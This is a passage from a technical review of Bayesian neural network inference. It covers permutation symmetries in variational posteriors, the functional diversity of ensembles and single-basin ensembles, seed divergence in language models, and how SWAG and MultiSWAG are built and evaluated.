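| None fixed | 0.115 | 0.684 |
| Few fixed at zero, in the pattern | 0.119 | 0.671 |
| Many fixed at zero, in the pattern | 0.107 | 0.728 |
| Many fixed at a nonzero constant, in the pattern | 0.076 | 1.027 |
| Equally many fixed at random positions | 0.096 | 0.877 |

Fixing weights at random gave about half the improvement of the best pattern. Rochussen takes the remaining difference as evidence that broken symmetry is responsible, but the control is imperfect because randomly placed constants also distinguish many of the units from one another. Fixing a few weights at zero also complicates this interpretation, since in theory that pattern removes every permutation symmetry, yet the network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Rochussen attributes this to other weights close to zero, which leave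 some pairs of units nearly interchangeable. That would also explain why nonzero constants worked better.

### Gaussians caught between copies

A single-mode approximation can also fail by settling between copies of a mode instead of on one. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows this with the model y = |w|x plus noise, in which w and −w are equivalent. The posterior is taken to be an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at c and −c, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the approximation q is a single Gaussian.

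At c = 0.4, the two peaks merge into one, and q predicts almost exactly as the true posterior does. At c = 1.5, the peaks are far apart and q covers only one of them, but its predictions are again nearly perfect. At c = 1.2, q spreads across both peaks and puts much of its mass on values near zero that fit the data badly. The KL divergence at c = 1.2, where the predictions are worst, lies between the other two, so a lower divergence in weight space does not guarantee better predictions.

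In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted a single Gaussian to two unit-variance Gaussian peaks and gradually increased the distance between them. The fit started exactly on one peak, but it moved to the midpoint when the peaks were up to about five standard deviations apart. At greater distances it stayed on one peak. This agrees with Ober's example, where the peaks are 4.8 standard deviations apart in the bad case and 6 in the good one. Minimizing KL(q || p) therefore favors a single mode only when the modes are well separated.

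Whether real copies are that close is harder to establish. The nearest copy of a network is generally one that swaps its two most similar units, and the more units a layer has, the more similar the closest pair is likely to be. Gelberg and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest copy is at most of the order of

(d_in + d_out) / log(d_h) × ‖w‖,

where d_in, d_out and d_h are the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The bound goes to zero relative to ‖w‖ as the layer widens, but very slowly. For handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the factor in front of ‖w‖ is about 233 at a width of 30. Two copies can never be more than 2‖w‖ apart, so unless the constant hidden in "of the order of" is tiny, the theorem says nothing about networks of this size.

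One remedy is to train the symmetrised posterior q_mix, the mixture of q₀ over all reorderings of the hidden units. The ELBO of q_mix equals that of q₀ plus the invariance gap, so it is higher unless q₀ is already symmetric. q₀ alone is enough for prediction.

The mixture has too many components to sum, so Gelberg and colleagues estimate the gap from q₀ and K − 1 random reorderings of it. This estimate cannot exceed log K, for the same reason that the true gap cannot exceed log M. With K = 20 the limit is 3.0 nats, whereas the gap for a layer of 30 units can be as large as 74.7. A random reordering also moves nearly all the units, so it almost never produces one of the nearby copies whose overlap with q₀ matters. Gelberg and colleagues suggest drawing nearby reorderings more often but leave this to future work.

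The gains were correspondingly small. In a network with two trainable weights, f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), fitted to a multiple of |x|, the ordinary Gaussian settled between the two copies, and symmetrising it prevented this. For the largest multiple, the test error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference much smaller than the variation across ten runs. On the digits, accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points with five hidden units and by 0.12 points with 30, from 95.43% to 95.55%. The improvement at 30 units is well outside the run-to-run variation of about 0.02 points, but too small for most users to notice.

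### Whether simple weight posteriors suffice

The clearest case of harm from symmetry occurs in a posterior with a single peak. Kurle and colleagues (2022) study a model whose output is the average of K weights plus noise. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the data determine only the average. In the other K − 1 directions, the true posterior stays as wide as the prior. A mean-field Gaussian cannot be narrow for the average and wide in all other directions, because that requires the weights to be negatively correlated. The same inability to represent correlations kept shallow mean-field networks overconfident between clusters of data.

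This model can be solved exactly. The prior variance of each weight grows with the number of weights, K, so that the prior over outputs is the same for any K. The true posterior's uncertainty about the output is therefore also independent of K. However, the best mean-field approximation is as uncertain about the output as the true posterior would be after only N/K observations instead of N, and its uncertainty approaches the prior's as K grows.

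This happens because an optimum can move only so far from the prior. If KL(q || prior) exceeded the largest improvement in fit that the data allow, the prior would have a higher ELBO. For ten observations with the values in the paper's plots, this limit is 171 nats. A mean-field Gaussian that gave the correct predictions would have an invariance gap that grows by about 2.1 nats with each weight after the first, and its KL divergence from the prior is at least as large as that gap. With more than about 83 weights, the divergence would exceed the limit, so this Gaussian cannot be the optimum.

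The model is an extreme case, because every observation has the same input. In a network, different inputs leave different directions free, and few directions may be free for all inputs. Kurle and colleagues have found no efficient way to compute the gap for layered networks, and their paper contains no experiments. It builds on a theorem about actual networks. Coker and colleagues (2022) proved that the best mean-field approximation reverts to the prior as the network widens, provided the activation function is odd (such as tanh), the likelihood is bounded and the dataset is fixed.

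Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) take the opposite position, arguing in the subtitle of *Liberty or Depth* that deep Bayesian networks "do not need complex weight posterior approximations". Kurle and colleagues summarise the paper as proving that, with at least two hidden layers, a mean-field approximation can come arbitrarily close to any true posterior over function values.

Depth can make up for independence between weights. Suppose a weight a feeds two later weights, b₁ and b₂, with no activation function in between. The input then affects the two outputs through the products ab₁ and ab₂, which can be correlated even though a, b₁ and b₂ are independent. If b₁ is close to 1 and b₂ is close to −1, raising a raises one product and lowers the other by about the same amount. A network needs this kind of offsetting to be uncertain in a gap in the data and still fit the points on both sides.

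Because of depth, a distribution with a single peak over the weights can represent two quite different functions, at least in principle. For example, if a has a standard Gaussian distribution, tanh(50a) is within 0.04 of either 1 or −1 about 97% of the time, so its distribution has two peaks.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Foong and colleagues proved a similar theorem for deeper networks, but found that training often missed the good solutions. Kurle and colleagues reconcile the results in the same way, noting that the family contains a good approximation but the proof does not guarantee that variational inference converges to it, and that the invariance gap is one reason it might not.

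The experiments mostly support this reading. The network in the sinc test underfitted even with five hidden layers, more than the universality theorem requires. With fixed skip connections added, the same mean-field family fitted the data, so independence between weights had not caused the underfitting.

Uncertainty between data clusters is a harder test, and the results are mixed. The three-layer mean-field network in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* was uncertain in the gap, but less so than HMC. In Rochussen's one-dimensional regression with two hidden layers, fixing many weights at ±5 produced wide uncertainty between the clusters, where ordinary mean-field inference had done poorly. Fixing weights also changes the prior over functions, which may account for some of that uncertainty. On this evidence, a simple weight posterior can be enough for a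 small, suitably designed network, but ordinary training does not reliably find one.

### What remains after alignment

If most of the modes are copies, relabelling the units might bring separate solutions together. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan tried this in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) with pairs of mean-field solutions trained from different random starts. Their algorithm reorders the units of one solution to match the means and standard deviations of its weights to those of the other as closely as possible. Finding the best orderings for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves the ordering of one layer at a time while holding the rest fixed.

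They then moved the means and standard deviations in a straight line from one solution to the other and measured the barrier, the largest drop in predictive likelihood along that line relative to its two ends. Blending the two distributions in changing proportions would show no barrier, because no probability would move through the region between them. The likelihood fell sharply on every dataset when the solutions were not aligned. Alignment removed the barrier for fully connected networks on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and nearly removed it for the deeper ResNet20. Wider networks had lower barriers after alignment.

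Rossi and colleagues conjecture that variational solutions are generally connected in this way once their units are aligned. If so, the log K argument is based on isolated peaks that many networks don't have, and the posterior without its copies is closer to one broad region. A single Gaussian would still be inadequate, because points along a path can have the same overall likelihood but give different predictions for individual inputs. A narrow Gaussian at one end of the path would miss those differences, just as it would miss a separate peak.

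Laurent and colleagues roughly checked how much of the distance between an approximation and the posterior is due to the copies. As a stand-in for the posterior, they trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. They drew 100 samples from each approximation and measured their distance from the stand-in by the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. They then repeated the measurement after removing the symmetries by sorting the units and rescaling each to length 1.

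| Method | One network | One network, symmetries removed | Ten networks | Ten networks, symmetries removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Mean-field | 9.0 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| SWAG | 6.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Laplace | 5.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Removing the symmetries increased most of the distances between the approximations and the reference, whereas it should have reduced them considerably if the main difference were missing copies. However, sorting and rescaling alter the space in which the statistic measures distance, so it is safer to compare distances within the same treatment than before and after removal. With the symmetries removed, approximations built on ten networks were still closer to the reference than those built on one, for all four methods. The same held on the other two datasets, except for SWAG on Tiny ImageNet. Covering several modes therefore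 seems to add more than extra copies. The reference, however, consists of separately trained networks rather than posterior samples, which favours any method that also trains several. Laurent and colleagues conclude only that symmetry explains part of the posterior's complexity, and they don't quantify that part.

They also proved that training is equally likely to end in any ordering of the units if the initial weights within each layer are independent and have the same distribution. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts therefore have practically no chance of ending in the same ordering. Their weights would be far apart even if they had learned the same function, so the only way to tell whether an ensemble has found functionally distinct modes is to compare predictions, not distances in weight space. Among the 1,000 networks, Laurent and colleagues found no sign of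 pairs that had learned nearly the same function.

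## Experiments on whether different random starts reach different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of separately trained image classifiers. Their study is usually cited for the explanation that ensembles work well because each random start leads to a different function. On CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71% and the deeper ResNet20 with 90%. They repeated some tests with ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and with ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

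"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" first compares networks by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It also measures disagreement, the share of test images to which two networks give different labels. Checkpoints from a single training run had similar weights and gave similar labels. Networks from different starts had weight vectors nearly at right angles, and every pair disagreed on about the same share of images.

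The orthogonal weights are weak evidence of different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, even found fully connected networks with nearly orthogonal weights and no loss barrier on the straight line between them. The case for different functions therefore depends on the disagreement between the networks' predictions.

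### Scoring diversity

Raw disagreement favours bad networks, because a network that makes many errors disagrees with everything. Fort and colleagues therefore divide it by the error rate:

diversity score = d / (1 − a),

where d is the share of images on which a network disagrees with a reference network, and a is that network's own accuracy.

Suppose the reference labels 80 of 100 images correctly, with ten possible classes. A network from another random start also gets 80 right and disagrees with the reference on 20 images, so its score is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1. If we change 26 of the labels in a copy of the reference at random, the copy's accuracy falls to about 60%, and its score is 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65. The copy disagrees with the reference more often than the independent network does, although its changes are only random noise. The score correctly ranks the independent network above the copy,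 but the copy's score is still fairly high.

For this reason Fort and colleagues plotted the score against accuracy and added two theoretical curves. The lower curve is for damaged copies like the one above. The upper curve is for networks whose errors are unrelated to those of the reference. With ten classes and 80% accuracy on both sides, unrelated errors would produce a disagreement of

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 8/9 = 0.356,

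or a score of 1.78. Real independent runs fell short of the upper curve, so their errors overlap more than chance would predict.

The score also counts disagreements that don't help an ensemble. If both networks in the example misclassified the same 20 images but chose different wrong labels, the score would again be 1, yet neither network could correct the other.

### Sampling around one solution

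Fort and colleagues compared independent runs with four ways of drawing new networks from around a trained one:

- Random directions: pick a direction in weight space at random and step along it by various amounts.
- Dropout: apply dropout to the trained network at various rates.
- Diagonal Gaussian: record the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last part of training, and draw each weight independently.
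- Low-rank Gaussian: find the few directions in which the weights moved most over that period, and draw from a Gaussian along those directions only.

All four sampling methods gained diversity by giving up accuracy. Independent runs had a better combination of diversity score and accuracy than any of them, for all three CIFAR-10 networks. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks.

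The methods differed considerably. Fort and colleagues sampled five networks with each method, showed them photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, which is zero when all five make the same predictions. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using ResNet-18 networks with dropout.

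| Source of the networks | Fort and colleagues | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 | 0.277 |
| Random directions | 0.155 | – |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 | – |
| Dropout | – | 0.122 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | – |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | – | 0.010 |

The difference between dropout and independent runs was smaller on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, at 0.022 against 0.037.

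A basin may contain more varied functions than the low values for the Gaussians suggest. The width of each Gaussian comes from how far the weights moved late in training, which may not match the width of the posterior. Sampling along random directions is not limited to that width, but a random line could easily miss the directions in which the good solutions lie.

One sampler is designed to move between modes within a single run by repeatedly raising the learning rate to leave a solution and lowering it to settle on another. Fort and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that its cycles produced less diverse functions than separate runs did. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise rate snapshot ensembles, which save one network per cycle of a similar schedule, as intermediate in diversity.

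Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) found contrary evidence in a study of learned features, *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*. For each sampled network, they generated the image that most strongly activates its output for a class such as "farm". The images varied more under dropout, even at a rate of 5%, than under a MultiSWAG posterior with ten modes. However, they trained a separate measure of distance between images for each method, so the amounts of variation are not strictly comparable. Also, networks that respond to different features can still give the same labels.

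Fort and colleagues then combined the two approaches by sampling around every member of an ensemble. On CIFAR-10 they used the medium network, drew ten samples around each solution, and rejected any with a validation accuracy below 65%. They measured accuracy and Brier score at different ensemble sizes. Local sampling improved both a single network and an ensemble, but training more members helped more than sampling around the existing ones. The same pattern held on corrupted images and on ImageNet, where random directions did best among the sampling methods they tried. Sampling or averaging weights helped less when the individual networks had converged to better solutions, so some of the benefit may come from compensating for imperfect training.

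### Low-loss paths between different functions

The loss usually rises sharply on the straight line between two independently trained networks, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which it stays low, a property called mode connectivity. To construct such a path, Fort and colleagues took points on the straight line and moved each to a nearby point with low training loss. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along this path, but the predictions changed substantially.

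A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ = x₂ in every training example and that the target equals their common value. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, so the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the prediction is w₁ − w₂. The training data do not constrain this difference, and it changes from 1 to −1 along the line.

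A classifier's predictions can change even on inputs that resemble the training data, because the loss is an average. A network can start misclassifying some images and correct its errors on the same number of others without changing its accuracy.

An approximation that stays close to one end of such a path misses the predictions made at the other end, as with the aligned variational solutions. In the two-weight model the path is also straight, so a single basin contains functions that make opposite predictions.

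### Ensembles confined to one basin

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of an ensemble's benefit networks in one basin can provide. It counted networks as sharing a basin if averaging their weights in random proportions did not noticeably reduce accuracy. For ordinary deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, this averaging lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points.

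The simplest single-basin ensemble in these experiments consists of checkpoints saved at regular intervals while a trained network continues training at a constant learning rate. A better version, the constrained ensemble, starts with one network trained for part of the schedule (40 of 190 epochs on CIFAR-100). Five copies of this network then finish training, each with the data in a different order. The network has trained long enough before copying that all five copies stay in the same basin.

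Lion and colleagues also tried to move an existing deep ensemble into one basin by reordering hidden units. Networks aligned to a common reference connected to that reference but not to one another, and averaging all their weights still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at least 41 points.

The distilled ensemble makes use of a deep ensemble that already exists. Each copy again starts from the partly trained network, but now it learns mainly to match the predicted probabilities of one member of the deep ensemble, with a smaller weight on the correct labels. The copies stay in one basin while each imitates a network from another. The table gives test accuracy in percent for five ResNet20 networks:

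| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the deep ensemble | 93.0 | 73.4 | 55.4 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 94.0 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Constrained | 94.2 | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| Distilled | 94.5 | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 78.2 | 62.9 |

The constrained ensemble scored 2.2 points lower than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 points lower on Tiny ImageNet, and distillation recovered most of the difference. Distillation was less effective for vision transformers, where the deep ensemble reached 44.1% on Tiny ImageNet, the constrained ensemble 39.5% and the distilled one 42.3%.

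Lion and colleagues conclude that competitive accuracy does not require leaving a basin. They reconcile this with the results of Fort and colleagues by noting that the earlier study sampled around fully trained solutions, whereas their own networks separate much earlier in training.

In their results, the recovery seems to come more from better members than from greater diversity. On CIFAR-100, the average member of the distilled ensemble was 75.3% accurate, against 73.5% in the constrained ensemble. Averaging predictions added 2.2 points in the distilled ensemble and 2.4 in the constrained one, compared with 4.7 in the deep ensemble.

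As a control, Lion and colleagues trained a deep ensemble with the same distillation objective. Its members improved to 75.2%, but the ensemble rose only from 78.2% to 78.4%, so the researchers think better training alone is unlikely to explain the recovery. Averaging these members, which lie in different basins, added 3.2 points, while averaging almost equally accurate members from one basin added 2.2. A single basin therefore still seems to limit how much the members complement one another.

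Hepburn and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for same-basin ensembles on CIFAR-10 when they counted shared mistakes, which the diversity score does not measure. Pairs of ResNets from one basin made the same wrong prediction on 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for pairs from different starts. The same-basin ensemble was 72.2% accurate, and the ensemble from different starts was 78.2% accurate. To build the same-basin ensemble, they trained two networks from one start on separate halves of the data and used points on the line between them as members. The whole ensemble therefore came from only two trained networks, which may explain some of the disadvantage.

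On this evidence, good accuracy does not require separate basins, but separate random starts remain the most reliable way to get diverse networks. The distilled ensemble cannot replace them because it requires training the deep ensemble first. The result also implies that a basin contains more useful variation than the usual Gaussian approximations to the Bayesian posterior capture, and that a better local method might recover some of it.

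### Disagreement and posterior probability

These experiments show that training reaches functions that disagree, but none of them measured the posterior, so they don't show that it gives each of those functions a substantial probability. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.1. An ensemble that weights them equally predicts 0.5. If networks that predict the same as A held 99% of the posterior mass and networks that predict the same as B held 1%, the Bayesian model average would be 0.892, even though A and B would disagree by the same amount.

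Knowing how often training reaches each function is not enough to tell how close an ensemble is to the posterior. More disagreement among the ensemble's members does not always bring it closer, because an ensemble could be too diverse, for example if some of its runs had trained badly.

Something similar happened with *Pythia*, a family of openly available language models trained from several random seeds. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final versions of the 410-million-parameter model. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the others than the others were from one another, and both runs had sudden spikes in the loss during training. Their predictions differed because training had gone wrong, so there is little reason to treat them as explanations of the data as plausible as the other runs.

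### Language models from different seeds

Whether the finding extends to transformers depends partly on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between next-word predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds per size. Early in training, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every model was still improving. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training. Predictions of rare words stayed especially different. The average for the largest model includes an outlier, seed 3.

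Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found the same trend across several model families. They measured the spread of an ensemble, meaning the average loss of its members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Among families trained from independent seeds, spread fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20. Larger models from different seeds are therefore more alike, but the decline in spread is slow, at 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters.

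They also tested constrained ensembles of text models with 0.8 to 170 million parameters. Pairs that shared the first 0.5% of training kept 90% or more of the spread between independent runs. Pairs that shared 12.5% kept 66% to 72%, and those that shared 62.5% kept 25% to 38%. Their fitted curve implies that runs that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread. Each model size had only one shared run and one independent run for comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

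Separately trained language models differ enough for ensembling to help. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they predict for a single model of unlimited size trained with their best single-model recipe. Averaging the weights of separately trained models instead gave results close to chance, as one would expect if the networks were in different basins.

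Kim and colleagues found that changing either the initial weights or the order of the data alone gave most of the benefit, with data order helping slightly more. Fort and colleagues had earlier found that the initial weights mattered more in image classifiers.

Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. One set of weights can thus reproduce most of an ensemble's average prediction, but not the disagreement between members, which helps identify inputs that the training data cover poorly.

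*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, tend to converge to similar functions even when their initial weights differ.

Even when members differ, their disagreement measures only part of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the average member's avoidable loss exactly into the spread among members and the ensemble's own avoidable loss. The second part includes mistakes that all the members share, for instance because the architecture is too small to represent the right answer. If every member makes the same confident mistake, the ensemble is just as confident, however many random starts it uses.

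## MultiSWAG: how it is built and its first tests

Fort and colleagues got their most diverse networks by training from separate random starts, and sampling around each trained network improved their ensembles a little more. MultiSWAG combines these two steps by fitting a SWAG Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks and averaging the predictions from weights drawn from these Gaussians.

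### Fitting one SWAG Gaussian

SWAG uses weights that a training run passes through anyway. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so its steps are noisy. Standard schedules lower the learning rate, which scales the steps, until the weights settle. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, 2019) instead held the learning rate at a fairly high constant value late in training. The weights kept moving around a region of low loss, and they saved snapshots of the weights along the way.

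Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data), with one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160. Training on ImageNet started from an already trained network and ran for ten more epochs, with four snapshots in each. A cyclical learning rate, which repeatedly falls and rises, can also be used if each snapshot comes from the low point of a cycle. Izmailov's *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning* (2023) examines both schedules.

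Call the snapshots w₁, …, w_T. The centre of the Gaussian is their mean,

m = (1/T) Σ_t w_t.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an older method, uses this mean as the weights of a single network. Its inventors argued that SGD tends to stop at the edge of a region of good weights and that the average lies nearer the middle, where networks generalise better.

The next ingredient is a variance for each weight,

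v = (1/T) Σ_t w_t² − m²,

where the squares apply to each weight separately. Running averages of w and w² are enough to compute m and v, so the method does not have to keep all the snapshots.

The variances alone ignore correlations between weights. To capture some of these, SWAG also stores the deviations d_t = w_t − m_t for the last r snapshots, where m_t is the running mean at that point. These deviations form the columns of a matrix D, and DDᵀ/(r − 1) estimates the covariance. This estimate has rank at most r, so it covers at most r directions in weight space. Maddox and colleagues used r = 20. For a million weights, D then has 20 million entries, compared with 10¹² for a full covariance matrix.

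The fitted distribution is

q(w) = N(m, ½[diag(v) + DDᵀ/(r − 1)]).

The factor of one half is there because both terms include the variance of each weight. Maddox and colleagues also tried other factors, and one half and one quarter worked best. To draw one set of weights, SWAG computes

w = m + (1/√2) √v ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(r − 1))) D z₂,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, z₁ contains one standard Gaussian number per weight, and z₂ contains r of them. The z₁ term moves every weight independently, while the z₂ term moves all of them together along directions in which training moved them.

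A case with two weights shows the effect of combining the two terms. Suppose the snapshots are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the weights always sum to 2. Each weight has v = 2/3. The low-rank term, with deviations taken from the final mean for simplicity, gives each weight a variance of 1 and the pair a covariance of −1. After adding and halving, the variances are 5/6 and the covariance is −1/2, so the sum of the weights has a variance of 2/3. The diagonal term alone would give 4/3, and the true value for the snapshots is zero. SWAG therefore keeps part of the negative covariance between the weights, which mean-field approximations lose entirely.

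For networks with batch normalisation, SWAG also has to recompute the normalisation statistics for each newly drawn w, which it does by passing training data through the network. During training, batch normalisation rescales the values in each layer by their mean and variance over the current batch, and it stores running estimates of both for use at prediction time. Those estimates were computed with the weights that training visited, and a new w produces different values in every layer. On ImageNet, a random 10% of the training images was enough to recompute the statistics. In a test with a WideResNet image classifier, skipping this step made the log-likelihood considerably worse.

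The prediction is the average over S draws. On CIFAR-100, about three draws matched the log-likelihood of the SWA network, and accuracy stabilized at about 30 draws, the number Maddox and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

### When SGD behaves like a sampler

This recipe doesn't explicitly use the posterior, so it needs an argument that the movement of the weights during SGD is related to posterior uncertainty. The argument starts from the training loss, which equals −log p(w | D)/N plus a constant when weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior, where N is the number of training examples.

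Consider a single weight with a minimum at zero and curvature h, so that the loss is ½hw². Each SGD step is

w ← w − η(hw + e),

where η is the learning rate and e is gradient noise with variance s². After many steps the variance V of the weight stops changing, which requires V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s². For small η this gives

V ≈ ηs²/(2h).

The posterior variance is 1/(Nh). The variance of the SGD iterates equals this when η = 2/(Ns²), which does not depend on h. So if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, one learning rate gives the right variance in both steep and flat directions.

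Maddox and colleagues tested whether SGD swings more widely along flat directions than steep ones, using the function (x + y)² + 0.05(x − y)², which curves 20 times more sharply along one diagonal than along the other. With equal noise in both directions, SGD settled into the correct Gaussian, elongated along the flatter diagonal. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changed the scale of the Gaussian but not its shape.

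The match depends on the noise. If s² were proportional to h, the curvature would cancel out of V, and SGD would spread equally in all directions no matter how elongated the posterior was.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei worked out the general theory in 2017. For d weights, batches of B examples and a noise covariance C, their best learning rate is

η* = (2B/N) × d / tr(C),

where tr(C), the trace, is the total noise variance over all weights. Maddox and colleagues computed this for two image classifiers and got values about ten times as large as the learning rates that work in practice. By the formula for V, a learning rate ten times too small makes the variance ten times too small as well. They suspect that the noise covers only some of the directions in weight space, which would make d too large a number to use in the formula.

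The theory also assumes the loss curves upwards in every direction. In a trained PreResNet-164, a deep image classifier, the curvatures ranged from −272 to 3,580. The negative value means the loss still falls in some direction, so the endpoint of training is not a local minimum, and no Gaussian can match the shape of the posterior there.

The evidence for the shape of SWAG's Gaussian is therefore empirical. Maddox and colleagues plotted the loss along the directions in which the Gaussian was widest, and found that the posterior was also wide there. But they checked only a few directions out of millions. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction, because SGD moves in a small subspace and a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. The Gaussian's width also depends on the learning rate, so users have to choose the learning rate by performance on held-out data.

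### One Gaussian against a small ensemble

Maddox and colleagues compared the resulting predictions on CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images, for which lower is better:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| One SGD network | 0.947 |
| Predictions of the snapshots, averaged | 0.784 |
| SWA | 0.737 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.677 |
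| SWAG, diagonal term only | 0.684 |
| SWAG | 0.660 |
| Three SGD networks | 0.692 |
| Five SGD networks | 0.648 |
| Three SWAG models | 0.618 |

A single SWAG model scored better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks, although the ensemble was more accurate (82.1% against 79.9%). SWAG's advantage therefore came from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Nearly three quarters of its improvement in score over a single SGD network came from using the SWA mean, before any sampling.

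Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a single number, tuned on held-out data, to make its probabilities less extreme. Applying it to SWA gave 77% of the further improvement that SWAG's sampling gave. On these images, much of the benefit of local spread could therefore come from lowering confidence overall. Temperature scaling gave a smaller share of the improvement when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes but different photographs. Negative log-likelihood was 1.36 with SWA, 1.22 with temperature scaling and 0.97 with SWAG, and accuracy was about 76% in all three cases.

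The last row of the table is essentially MultiSWAG, though not under that name. One conference reviewer of Wilson and Izmailov's 2020 paper pointed out that its contribution was to test the idea at length. The 2019 result is a single number for one architecture, reported without the ensemble of three SWA networks that would show how much the sampling contributed.

### From one run to several

To build MultiSWAG, one trains K networks from different random starts and fits a SWAG Gaussian to each run. The approximate posterior is the equal mixture of these Gaussians. One then draws S sets of weights from each Gaussian, refreshes the batch-normalisation statistics of each draw, and averages all the predictions:

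p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/KS) Σ_k Σ_s p(y | x, w_ks).

MultiSWAG has to average predictions across runs, because the runs end in different basins and averaging their weights would ruin accuracy. Snapshots from a single run stay close enough together that the average of their weights is a good network.

Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble of K networks, since the snapshots come from the same runs. Prediction takes S times as long, and the method also needs extra memory and tuning. Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWA for users who lack the compute for the extra predictions. It keeps only the K means and averages their predictions, so it needs the same compute at prediction time as a deep ensemble.

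The mean of a Gaussian can replace draws from it when the draws are close to the mean. If a draw is m + δ, where m is the mean, its prediction differs from the prediction at m by a term proportional to δ, which averages to zero, plus terms of order δ² and smaller. The average prediction of the draws is therefore close to the prediction at m. However, using only the mean discards the disagreement among the draws, so MultiSWA has no measure of uncertainty within a basin.

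### Variance within and between basins

The law of total variance separates the two sources of disagreement. If basin k has an average prediction f_k and a local variance v_k, and f̄ is the mean of the f_k, the equal mixture has variance

(1/K) Σ_k v_k + (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − f̄)².

Suppose three members predict 2, 5 and 8 for some input, each with a local variance of 0.5. Their mean is 5, and the variance between them is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6.

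| Approximation | Mean prediction | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SWAG Gaussian | 2, 5 or 8 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble of the three centres | 5 | 6 | 2.45 |
| MultiSWAG | 5 | 6.5 | 2.55 |

A single SWAG model misses most of the uncertainty, and its prediction depends on which training run produced it. Adding the local spread to the ensemble raises the standard deviation by only 4%. For an input where the members predict 4.9, 5 and 5.1, the variance between them is below 0.01, and nearly all of MultiSWAG's variance of 0.51 comes from the local spread.

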